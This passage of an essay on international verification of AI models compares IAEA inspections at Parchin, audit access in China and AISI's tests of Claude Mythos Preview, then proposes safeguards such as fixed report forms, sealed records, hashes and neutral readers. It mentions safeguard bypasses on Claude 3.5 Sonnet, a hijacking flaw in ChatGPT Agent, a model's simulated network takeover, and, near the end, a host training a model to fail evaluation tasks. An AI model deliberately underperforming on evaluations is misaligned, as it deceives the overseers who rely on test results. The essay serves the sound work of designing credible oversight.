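4. The IAEA's director-general pays a visit, as a courtesy from Iran.

An environmental sample is usually a cloth wiped over a surface. Laboratories can find single microscopic particles on the cloth, so samples can reveal past activity in a building long after the equipment has gone. It also matters who takes the sample, because a clean cloth or a wipe from the wrong wall would ruin the result.

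Critics said that Iran was inspecting itself. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, told reporters that he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible work on nuclear weapons had used its own people to collect such samples. An Iranian spokesman added to the concern by saying that no IAEA experts had been present. Members of the US Congress objected to the secrecy of the terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 411* (2015) declared that the president had not sent Congress the side agreements the law required him to send, and that the period for reviewing the nuclear deal had therefore not begun. Critics also worried that other countries would demand the same treatment. Two Republicans asked the IAEA to confirm that Parchin would set no precedent, according to *Cotton, Pompeo Ask IAEA Director General to Clarify Claims* (2015), from Senator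 Tom Cotton's office.

The IAEA's director-general, Yukiya Amano, had answered the first reports in August, saying that the arrangements were technically sound and that he was legally bound to keep them confidential, as he was for hundreds of others (Amano, 2015, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*). In September, after the sampling, he confirmed that Iranians had done the swiping, but under the IAEA's responsibility and monitoring (Amano, 2015, *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). His deputy, Tero Varjoranta, said that cameras had filmed the sampling, satellite positioning had tracked it, and the IAEA had agreed on every spot in advance. He counted more than 40 earlier occasions on which an inspected country's own people had taken the samples (Associated Press, 2015, *UN agency*).

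These precautions answer much of the objection. The cameras and tracking make it hard to wipe the wrong wall, and the IAEA's seals make it hard to swap a sample afterwards. The weakest point was probably the equipment, which was Iranian, so the result also depended on how well the IAEA had checked it beforehand. *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (2016), from the Swedish arms control institute SIPRI, called swiping by Iranian technicians unusual but "by no means technically compromising", at least with witnesses physically present. Varjoranta's 40 precedents don't fully answer Heinonen's point, which was about countries under suspicion.

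Iran had told the IAEA that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratory found in the samples none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage would have left behind. It did find two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed, which the IAEA considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images supported earlier reports of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. The IAEA concluded that its information did not support Iran's account of the building.

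The evidence collected by Iran's own staff still contradicted Iran's account, but it settled much less than it might have in 2012. Thorough washing could have removed traces of stored chemicals along with any traces of weapons tests, so the absence of those chemicals doesn't by itself show that Iran's account was false. The condition of the building mattered much more than who took the samples. The IAEA concluded that Iran's building work in the years before the visit had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify anything.

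Governments reacted according to what they thought of the nuclear deal. The White House said that the sampling disproved its critics' claims, while three Republican congressmen cited the same sampling as a reason to keep sanctions in place. On 15 December 2015 the IAEA's board of governors, in a resolution reproduced by the IAEA, noted the final assessment and closed its consideration of the matter despite the unfavourable finding. US Secretary of State Kerry welcomed the decision in *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015) because the board could now turn to enforcing the new deal.

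In June 2016 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US officials thought the uranium particles found at Parchin probably came from past work on nuclear weapons. In *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), Heinonen then asked what had become of the material the particles came from.

The IAEA did better at another location in Iran a few years later. From November 2018, satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there, much as they had at Parchin, but this time the IAEA got in by February 2019 and took the samples itself. It later reported to its board that it had found natural uranium particles whose composition suggested they might have come from uranium conversion, a step in making nuclear fuel (IAEA, 2021). Iran's failure to explain material at undeclared sites was one of the reasons the board found the country in breach of its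 obligations in June 2025. The locations differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the inspectors evidently had more to find after a delay of three months than after one of three and a half years.

### Britain's tests of American models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. The companies whose models it tests are mostly American, and no law obliges them to cooperate. AISI's findings can reach ministers without becoming public, so its position is closer than METR's to that of B's experts. In a February 2024 statement of its approach, AISI said it planned to publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Companies presumably have some say over what counts as proprietary, since they know best what a competitor would want.

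The AI Security Institute's (AISI) most prominent result so far concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI had early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness to reach hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

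The other test resembled the one in the invented example. AISI had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score that B's experts want to take home in the example.

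Besides the score, AISI published the average number of steps the model completed across all ten attempts, which was 22 out of 32. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway. A minister couldn't have learned this from "3 out of 10" or from a green light. AISI also cautioned that the simulated networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, but AISI warned that this did not prove the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

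A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Under A and B's rule, the first version would have been under the limit and the newer one over it. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could partly be luck. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded 9 times in 20 between them, the newer one would have six or more of those successes nearly one time in five. Luck is a less likely explanation because the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which the first version had failed to do.

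AISI's post on the first version does not mention whether Anthropic read the text before publication or asked for changes, and it has no redaction statement like those METR prints. The findings are detailed and sober, but an outside reader can't tell whether anything was removed.

The Mythos results also do not show how AISI handles a finding that a company would rather suppress. Anthropic had described the model as too powerful for general release, so an official test that found it unusually good at hacking matched the company's announcement. A finding about weak safeguards is a better test, because it suggests that the company did its job badly. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included such a finding. The American testers reported that they could get round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.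 They softened this by adding, correctly, that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

That American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, the government announced that the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement left open what the institute could publish. CAISI's hosts are domestic companies, which the American government can regulate or refuse to buy from, so CAISI has less need than AISI to bargain for every permission.

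Evaluators can also report their findings to the company instead of publishing them. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem within one business day. The public learned of a serious flaw from the host, after the repair and in the host's words. A would probably like to treat the badly closed connection in the same way. That may be the right course for a flaw that criminals could use at once, as long as the evaluator's government hears about it independently.

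### Why some findings carried more weight

| Case | Did the evaluators see originals? | Who controlled the evidence? | What did refusal cost the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audits, from 2022 | Yes, complete papers | The PCAOB chose the files; by the Chinese account, Chinese regulators passed them on | Its companies could lose their American listings |
| WHO-China study | Only summaries of some patient records | China | Criticism |
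| Parchin | Yes, but from an altered building | Iran until the visit; then Iran's staff under the IAEA's cameras and seals | Possibly a delay in lifting sanctions |
| AISI and Mythos Preview | Yes, AISI ran the model on its own tests | Anthropic supplied the model; AISI built the tests | Little, since testing is voluntary |

Access to original records best explains which reports governments accepted. Once their inspectors could read whole files, American regulators relied on the audit findings and used them to criticise the firms. The 14 governments specifically noted that the WHO team had lacked original data. The evidence did not have to be public, since hardly anyone outside the PCAOB has read the Chinese work papers. Officials seem content to rely on a colleague who saw the originals.

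Parchin shows that original evidence can lose its value before anyone examines it. Each of the IAEA's swabs was probably authentic, but years of building work had taken place between the suspected tests and the sampling. An AI laboratory could alter its evidence with much less effort. A's staff can delete old transcripts or retrain a model in an afternoon, and satellite images would not reveal it. B's experts might then inspect every file on the site without redactions and still not see what had been removed or changed.

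It is harder to be certain that the threat of delisting changed China's policy. China accepted unredacted access within two years of the American law, after refusing it for much longer, and the PCAOB credits the law for the change. However, this is the only one of these cases that combined a heavy penalty with a change of policy, and China had its own reasons for wanting to keep its companies' access to foreign investors. The penalty would also have hurt the Americans who owned the shares.

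How the threat was triggered may have mattered as much as its size. Under the 2020 law, the PCAOB decided only whether it had complete access, and a trading ban would follow automatically if it kept finding that it did not. The IAEA's board had no such rule in 2015. Its members had to decide how to respond to an awkward finding while several of them were trying to save a deal with the same host, and they chose to close the file. A government that needs the host's cooperation on something else will be tempted to accept a weak report, whatever its experts think of it.

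Prior distrust makes these cases harder to interpret. Republicans and the White House had the same facts about the cameras and seals at Parchin, but they interpreted the sampling procedure in opposite ways. There are too few cases to separate the effect of good access from the effect of good relations. Britain trusts an American company more readily than the United States trusts the Chinese government, and AISI's results might have been received more skeptically if a Chinese company had supplied the model on identical terms.

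A and B's situation would be closer to that of the United States and China, except that American regulators could threaten a third party, the Chinese companies, and still return to inspect again the following year. If B left the treaty, it would also give up its next visit to A's laboratory.

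## Ways to protect secrets without losing credibility

B cannot threaten to expel A's companies from a stock exchange, so if its ministers are to believe a report that A has reviewed, the two governments have to write safeguards into their agreement before the experts travel. The main candidates are a fixed report form, a short list of grounds for review, a sealed record kept on site, a hash of the full report, a neutral reader, a right to object and visits in return. Each protects some secrets better than others and stops only some kinds of interference. All have drawbacks, and a determined host can get around any one of them.

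### A form agreed before the visit

A report with little free text leaves the host less wording to dispute. OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) cut back the narrative in chemical inspection reports and used more tables, partly to make the reports more consistent. Inspectors put what the plant declared in one column and what they verified in the next. Elsewhere they only delete "was" or "was not", whichever doesn't apply. They also describe how good their access to records was, and list any of their equipment that the host refused to admit when they arrived.

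A and B could agree on a similar form for the break-in test. It might have spaces for the number of valid attempts, the number of successes, one cause for each failure, chosen from a fixed list, and anything the experts asked to see but did not. Requiring every space to be filled would prevent A from leaving an awkward line blank.

This protects any secret that has no space on the form, such as the experts' guess about the model's design. It also keeps "the model failed seven times" from gradually becoming "results were mixed". But fixed fields leave no room for unexpected findings, such as the badly closed connection. The chemical inspectors' form allows for these with free-text sections for "uncertainties" and "issues requiring further attention". A and B would need at least one such section, and A's reviewer would probably spend most of the time on it.

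### What Anthropic agreed not to touch

In 2026, Anthropic combined fixed questions with a short list of grounds in a pilot with three outside groups: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot. Its subject was how people use Claude models, which is much less sensitive than whether an unreleased model can break into networks.

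Each group wrote a list of questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per study. Software clustered similar answers to the open-ended questions, and Claude wrote a short description of each cluster. The researchers received the descriptions and the counts, but never saw a conversation.

The contracts let Anthropic review the results on four grounds only:

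- the privacy of users;
- information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies;
- Anthropic's confidential information;
- the accuracy of the research.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the number of redactions, a figure few hosts have published. Anthropic otherwise had no say over the findings, and the researchers could publish results inconvenient for the company.

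| Study | Clusters that Anthropic redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The affected clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice as large in Stanford's, so the share of clusters affected understates the redactions. The Oxford figure also leaves out an entire question. Anthropic removed every answer to it because staff strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. They may well have been right, but a host that reports only a percentage can hide a large deletion by not counting it.

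Every study had material redacted, so readers learn nothing from a redaction alone. The brief reasons Anthropic gave the researchers for each one are more useful. Where clusters described misuse of Claude, Anthropic released what people had tried to do but removed descriptions of how they got around its safeguards. A and B could make the same distinction by having the report state that the model reached the marked file but omit the commands it used to get there.

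"Accuracy" is the ground that a less scrupulous host would abuse, because it could call any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic used it to request corrections to descriptions of its method, and says that the conclusions are the researchers' alone. A and B would do better to drop this ground and let A attach its comments instead, as chemical inspectors do.

Anthropic let its Societal Impacts team, the researchers who ran the pilot, make the final decision on what data to share. They had more reason than a legal department would to want the studies published, though they work for the same company. Anthropic also published the exact data its partners received, so outsiders can check the partners' conclusions against it. Anthropic does not mention any outsider who saw the removed clusters and could judge whether its reasons for removing them were fair.

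The pilot took a lot of staff time and was slow. It began in February, and Anthropic published in August. Errors were also hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a strange result. The partners had rehearsed their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories when Claude applied them to real users. B's experts could rehearse their form on a model that anyone can download, but they should still expect some questions to fail on A's model.

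The pilot is only modest evidence that hosts will accept narrow grounds for redaction. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted. It also risked little by giving up most of its control over reporting, because it had given the researchers so little access. A would give B's experts much more to report.

### A sealed record in the host's building

A list of causes on a form won't satisfy a minister who suspects that the list is hiding something. Someone from B's side may eventually need to read the transcripts again. A will not want the transcripts to leave the site, but B's experts could return and read them there.

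The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, is the template for its agreements with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 8, a state can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive information about a plant's design on the state's own premises. The state then does not have to send the information to the agency, provided it remains available on those premises for "ready further examination". A state that stopped letting inspectors back to see the drawings would lose its justification for not sending them. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe another protection: a state may have the agency treat a commercially sensitive part of a plant as a "black box" that routine inspectors normally do not enter.

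Paragraph 8 doesn't mention a seal, and it covers the host's drawings rather than the inspectors' findings. The seal comes from chemical inspections. The U.S. government's *Facility Agreements* contains a model contract for inspections of American sites that handle the most tightly controlled chemicals. It sorts documents into three classes:

1. papers that inspectors may take away;
2. papers that they may use only on site;
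3. papers that they may read only on site and under direct supervision.

The inspectors can ask for papers in the last two classes to be kept in a container under joint seal for future inspections. An annex to the OPCW's report form lists the container's contents and the number of each seal.

A and B could seal the ten transcripts, the experts' full report and a copy of the tested model. The copy would be valuable because a company may deactivate a model before anyone can question it again, as METR found at OpenAI. B's experts could also return a year later with better tools and find that the model does succeed in half of its attempts. A would worry about this possibility and might insist that any repeat test use the original tools.

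The sealed record keeps the text of the transcripts inside A's building and lets B detect if A later rewrites or deletes them. A seal shows that someone opened the box but can't stop them, so B's experts should leave out anything they don't want A to read. The box is cheap, and the main burden on A is a standing promise to let foreign experts back in.

B would not have to reopen every box. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for adversaries who want to avoid getting caught, which is that cheating stops paying when:

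chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

Suppose B reopens one box in five and is certain to notice any tampering in those boxes. To deter A, getting caught must lose it more than five times what it would gain by tampering. This works only if A's refusal to open a box counts as getting caught. Otherwise A can tamper with the records and then refuse B's experts access.

If B took home hashes of the sealed files, a single faulty bit on the drive would make a file fail the check and raise a false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspecting side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on escalating steps of disclosure and investigation, to be followed until they identify either an error or malice. Keeping two copies on separate drives would settle the simplest cases,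 because random damage is unlikely to affect both in the same place.

### A hash of the full report

B's government will see the version that A has cleared, and may hear years later that the original was much more alarming. The experts can make such a claim checkable by computing a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, of their full report before A's reviewer changes anything. B takes the hash home and the full text stays in the sealed container. If A ever releases a deleted passage, B can use the hash to check that its experts wrote it. If a retired expert falsely claims that A deleted a warning, A can open the full text to disprove the claim.

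The random string that the experts add before hashing should stay in the container with the report, because it could help B's government work out what A redacted. Suppose A deletes one number from the report, the estimate of 400 billion weights, and B's government has both the hash and the string. Officials could fill the gap with every number from 1 billion to 1,000 billion, in steps of a billion, and hash the result each time. A laptop would find the match almost at once.

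Hashing each paragraph separately, with its own random string, would let A reveal one disputed paragraph and keep the others secret, with almost no extra work. But B can use a hash to verify a text only once somebody produces the text, and A can refuse indefinitely. If A did refuse, B could not use the hash without the right to reopen the container.

### A reader who sees both versions

A third party could compare the full report with the redacted one and say whether the difference matters. Outsiders have already done similar reviews. METR judged whether Anthropic had removed too much from its own risk report. In the usage pilot, researchers at Imperial College London checked whether Anthropic was releasing too much. With two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, they could not identify any user, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to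 raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.

International law deals more with leaks than with excessive secrecy. Under the OPCW's confidentiality rules, a commission settles disputes over breaches of confidentiality involving a member state and the organisation. A host whose secrets have leaked can go to it, but it does not handle complaints that a host has hidden too much. This is tolerable for challenge inspections because the Secretariat has already decided what goes into the report. A and B have no secretariat, so their reader would have to handle disputes over both leaks and excessive secrecy.

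A and B could borrow the IAEA's method of choosing arbitrators to choose their reader. Under the model safeguards agreement, each side of a dispute names an arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chairman. If anyone fails to act within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The tribunal's decisions are binding. A month is a long time for findings about an AI model, so A and B should choose their reader before the visit. The IAEA's procedure excludes disputes over the IAEA board's finding that it cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material, but a reader who could not examine the main finding would be of little use to B.

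The reader could tell B, yes or no, whether any deleted passage would change an answer on the form. This reveals very little to B, stops A from deleting evidence of danger by calling it a trade secret, and relieves an honest A of suspicion. With the invented figures used earlier, a redaction raised B's belief that the model was dangerous from 30 per cent to 51 per cent. If the reader caught nine in ten of the deletions that hid a danger and never objected to an honest one, a "no" would lower that to about 33 per cent.

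Such a person would be hard to find. He or she has to understand AI models well, satisfy A's security service and have no stake in the result, and many of the best-qualified people work for companies or governments that have one. A would also be sharing secrets with one more person whose memory it can't search. And the reader sees only what the experts wrote, so he or she wouldn't learn about anything that A kept from the experts.

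### Objections that the host cannot delete

The American model contract for chemical inspections requires the host to put its refusals on record. If the host cannot agree to a sample the inspectors want, it must explain why in writing, with supporting documents, and the explanation goes into the preliminary findings. If it bans photography in an area for safety reasons, its explanation goes in with the team leader's comments.

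An objection is more useful if somebody has to act on it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must report any question they could not resolve on site. If the report contains uncertainties, the Director-General asks the host to clear them up. If the host can't, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, a committee of member governments, without delay.

B's experts could have a standard sentence for reporting a redaction, such as "A removed item 4 under ground 2, and we consider it important to our answer". It reveals no secret, and the agreement would bar A from editing it. The experts should also be able to withdraw their conclusion and report that they cannot say whether the model is under the limit. Everyone who received the report would then know of the withdrawal, whereas a company could leave METR's study of four companies without the public hearing of it.

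A might fear that B's experts would object to everything to embarrass it, but it could attach a reply, and the neutral reader could contradict frivolous objections. Reluctance to object is probably a bigger problem. Experts who hope to come back, or whose foreign ministry is negotiating a trade deal with A, may decide that item 4 is not important enough to object to. It would help if the form always recorded the number of A's deletions and the grounds for each, even if no one complained.

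### Visits in return

If A's experts also visit B's laboratory under the same rules, A has a reason to keep its own redactions modest, because a ground for review broad enough to hide A's embarrassments will also hide B's. Reciprocity doesn't protect any particular secret, but it makes each government think harder about what it needs to protect. Inspections under New START were reciprocal in this way.

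If one government opened its laboratories after the other, it could match its redactions to what it had received. The two could prevent this by opening their laboratories at about the same time, or by exchanging hashes of their cleared reports before the reports themselves, so that neither could change its text after reading the other's.

Reciprocity fails when the two sides have unequal secrets. If B's best model is two years behind A's, B gives up little by letting A's evaluators in, and A may want stricter rules than B does. Reciprocity can also fail between equals. If A deletes five passages for good reasons and B deletes five in reply, A may delete ten on the next visit, and after a few rounds neither side's report is useful.

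### Why a regulator's full copy does not help a foreign government

Recent AI laws address the same conflict more simply by letting an authority see the full document while the public gets a redacted one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to this. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the EU's AI Office their safety report on a model without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. They also promise to publish a summary where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

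The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar rule. Developers would publish a redacted safety protocol, and the state's attorney general and homeland security division could request a version with only the redactions that federal law required. New York has since agreed to changes that bring the act closer to California's law.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This resembles the sealed container, except that the developer alone controls access: nobody automatically receives the full text, and the state has to rely on its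 legal powers to see it.

All three arrangements depend on an authority that can punish the company. A regulator who suspects an improper redaction can investigate, and a court can settle the dispute. The company can hand over secrets because the officials who receive them have a legal duty to keep them and answer to the same courts. None of this holds between A and B. B can't fine A's laboratory, and A can't prosecute an official in B's capital who passes on a training method. More fundamentally, the regulator's job is to protect the public from the company, while A's redactions exist to keep secrets from B. Giving B the full text and the public a redacted one would defeat that purpose.

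The European code is a partial exception, because American companies have signed it even though the AI Office is a foreign authority to them. They accept this because they want to sell in Europe. The duty to report comes with putting a model on the European market, so it would not cover an unreleased model in A's laboratory. The exception for national security law would also let A's government intervene over the material B most wanted to read.

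International organisations have an arrangement that works between states, in which the full text goes to an office that belongs to neither side. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency may not pass what it learns to any state or person, with two exceptions. It can give specific information to its board and to staff who need it, and it can publish summaries if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, although the organisation itself accepts no liability. A and B could set up a small joint office like this, but two rivals with no neutral staff would probably find it easier to agree on a single reader.

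### The four findings under a combined agreement

Suppose A and B adopt most of these rules together:

- The experts fill in the agreed form, including one free-text section of 100 words.
- A may delete only details that would let a reader repeat an attack, enter A's site, or learn how A built the model. It may not delete a score, a box on the form or the existence of a finding.
- A has 48 hours. If it does not answer, the form goes home without the free text.
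- The transcripts, the full report and the tested model stay under joint seal. B takes the hashes and may return once within a year.
- A neutral reader compares the two versions, and the experts may record an objection or withdraw their conclusion.
- A's experts visit B on the same terms.

| Finding | What B learns | What A keeps | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 3 of 10 | The score, and how many attempts the network spoiled | Nothing about the score itself | Which failures were the network's fault |
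| Transcripts | One cause for each failure, and how far the model got | The text, and any training tricks in it | Whether the causes on the form are fair, until B returns |
| Weakness in the test environment | That the model could have reached other machines, and whether A has closed the gap | The location and the method | How serious it was |
| Guess about the design | Nothing in writing | The number, as far as documents go | What the experts may say at home |

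The argument about the score could decide the visit, because four crashes of the practice network would be enough to put the model over the limit if crashed attempts don't count. A will say that a crash is a failure like any other. The easiest solution is to agree beforehand that the experts will repeat any spoiled attempt before they leave, so that the form always shows ten valid attempts. This might add a day to the visit, but that is better than a dispute between the two foreign ministries.

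B would learn more from the transcripts than under any of the three treaties examined earlier. Its officials would know, for example, that in four failures the model was one command away from reaching the file, and they could send someone back to check. They still could not show the evidence to an ally.

The free-text section might describe the weakness this way: "During testing we found a connection through which the model could have reached other machines on the site. A closed it on the fourth day." A would probably prefer to remove the first sentence, but none of its three grounds covers it, because nobody could break in with so little detail. However, the four experts know exactly where the connection was, and B's intelligence service could ask them.

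The same is true of the guess about the design, where the rules achieve least. They keep the number out of any document that B could show to a company or an ally, but B's government can still learn it in private conversation.

### What the rules leave to the host

The rules on that list apply only after the experts have made their findings. A host that can no longer control the report may restrict the visit instead. It could offer the experts an older model, a shorter stay or a narrower question, then approve everything they write. OpenAI limited METR's report on the Hugging Face attack more by choosing the dates and questions than by deleting text. An agreement with good redaction rules might therefore still produce credible reports on unimportant questions.

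Recording every refusal on the form helps only with things the experts knew to ask for. If they had never heard of a stronger model in another building, they would not have asked to see it, and the form would contain no refusal.

The host can also refuse the next visit, and a sealed container is useless to experts who can't return to it. Iran's record is discouraging even though it has a legal duty to admit IAEA inspectors. The model agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors. The agency must then propose others, and only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the board. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024), the IAEA condemned Iran for withdrawing its acceptance of several key inspectors and not reinstating them. The IAEA (2025) later reported on a new Iranian law that could affect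 inspections, and its director-general told Iran that it could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. According to the IAEA (2026), the director-general also offered to discuss how inspectors might get into the sites affected by the June 2025 attacks, and to take Iran's security concerns into account. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025.

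A could use the milder of these methods without breaking any promise. For example, it could object to the one expert who found the badly closed connection and accept the other three, who might not know where to look when they opened the box. To limit this, B could ask A to approve ten experts for two years at a time, then choose among them without further consent.

Preparation is the hardest to prevent. In a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 36 hours after the inspectors reach the country to bring them to the edge of the site. It is hard to clean a chemical plant in that time, but a laboratory can swap one model for another in minutes. Cankaya points out that an attacker can test its methods in secret on copies of the verification equipment and use only those that work reliably. A could do this with the form by running the agreed test on several versions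 of its model and presenting whichever one passed comfortably. The more precisely the two governments fix the questions in advance, the easier this becomes.

B can recover some of the surprise by agreeing with A on a long list of tasks and drawing the ones it will use after its experts arrive. If the list has 200 tasks and the experts draw ten, A can still train its model to fail all 200, but the model risks becoming suspiciously bad at ordinary network administration. The experts could check for this by including a few harmless administration tasks that any model of that size ought to pass.
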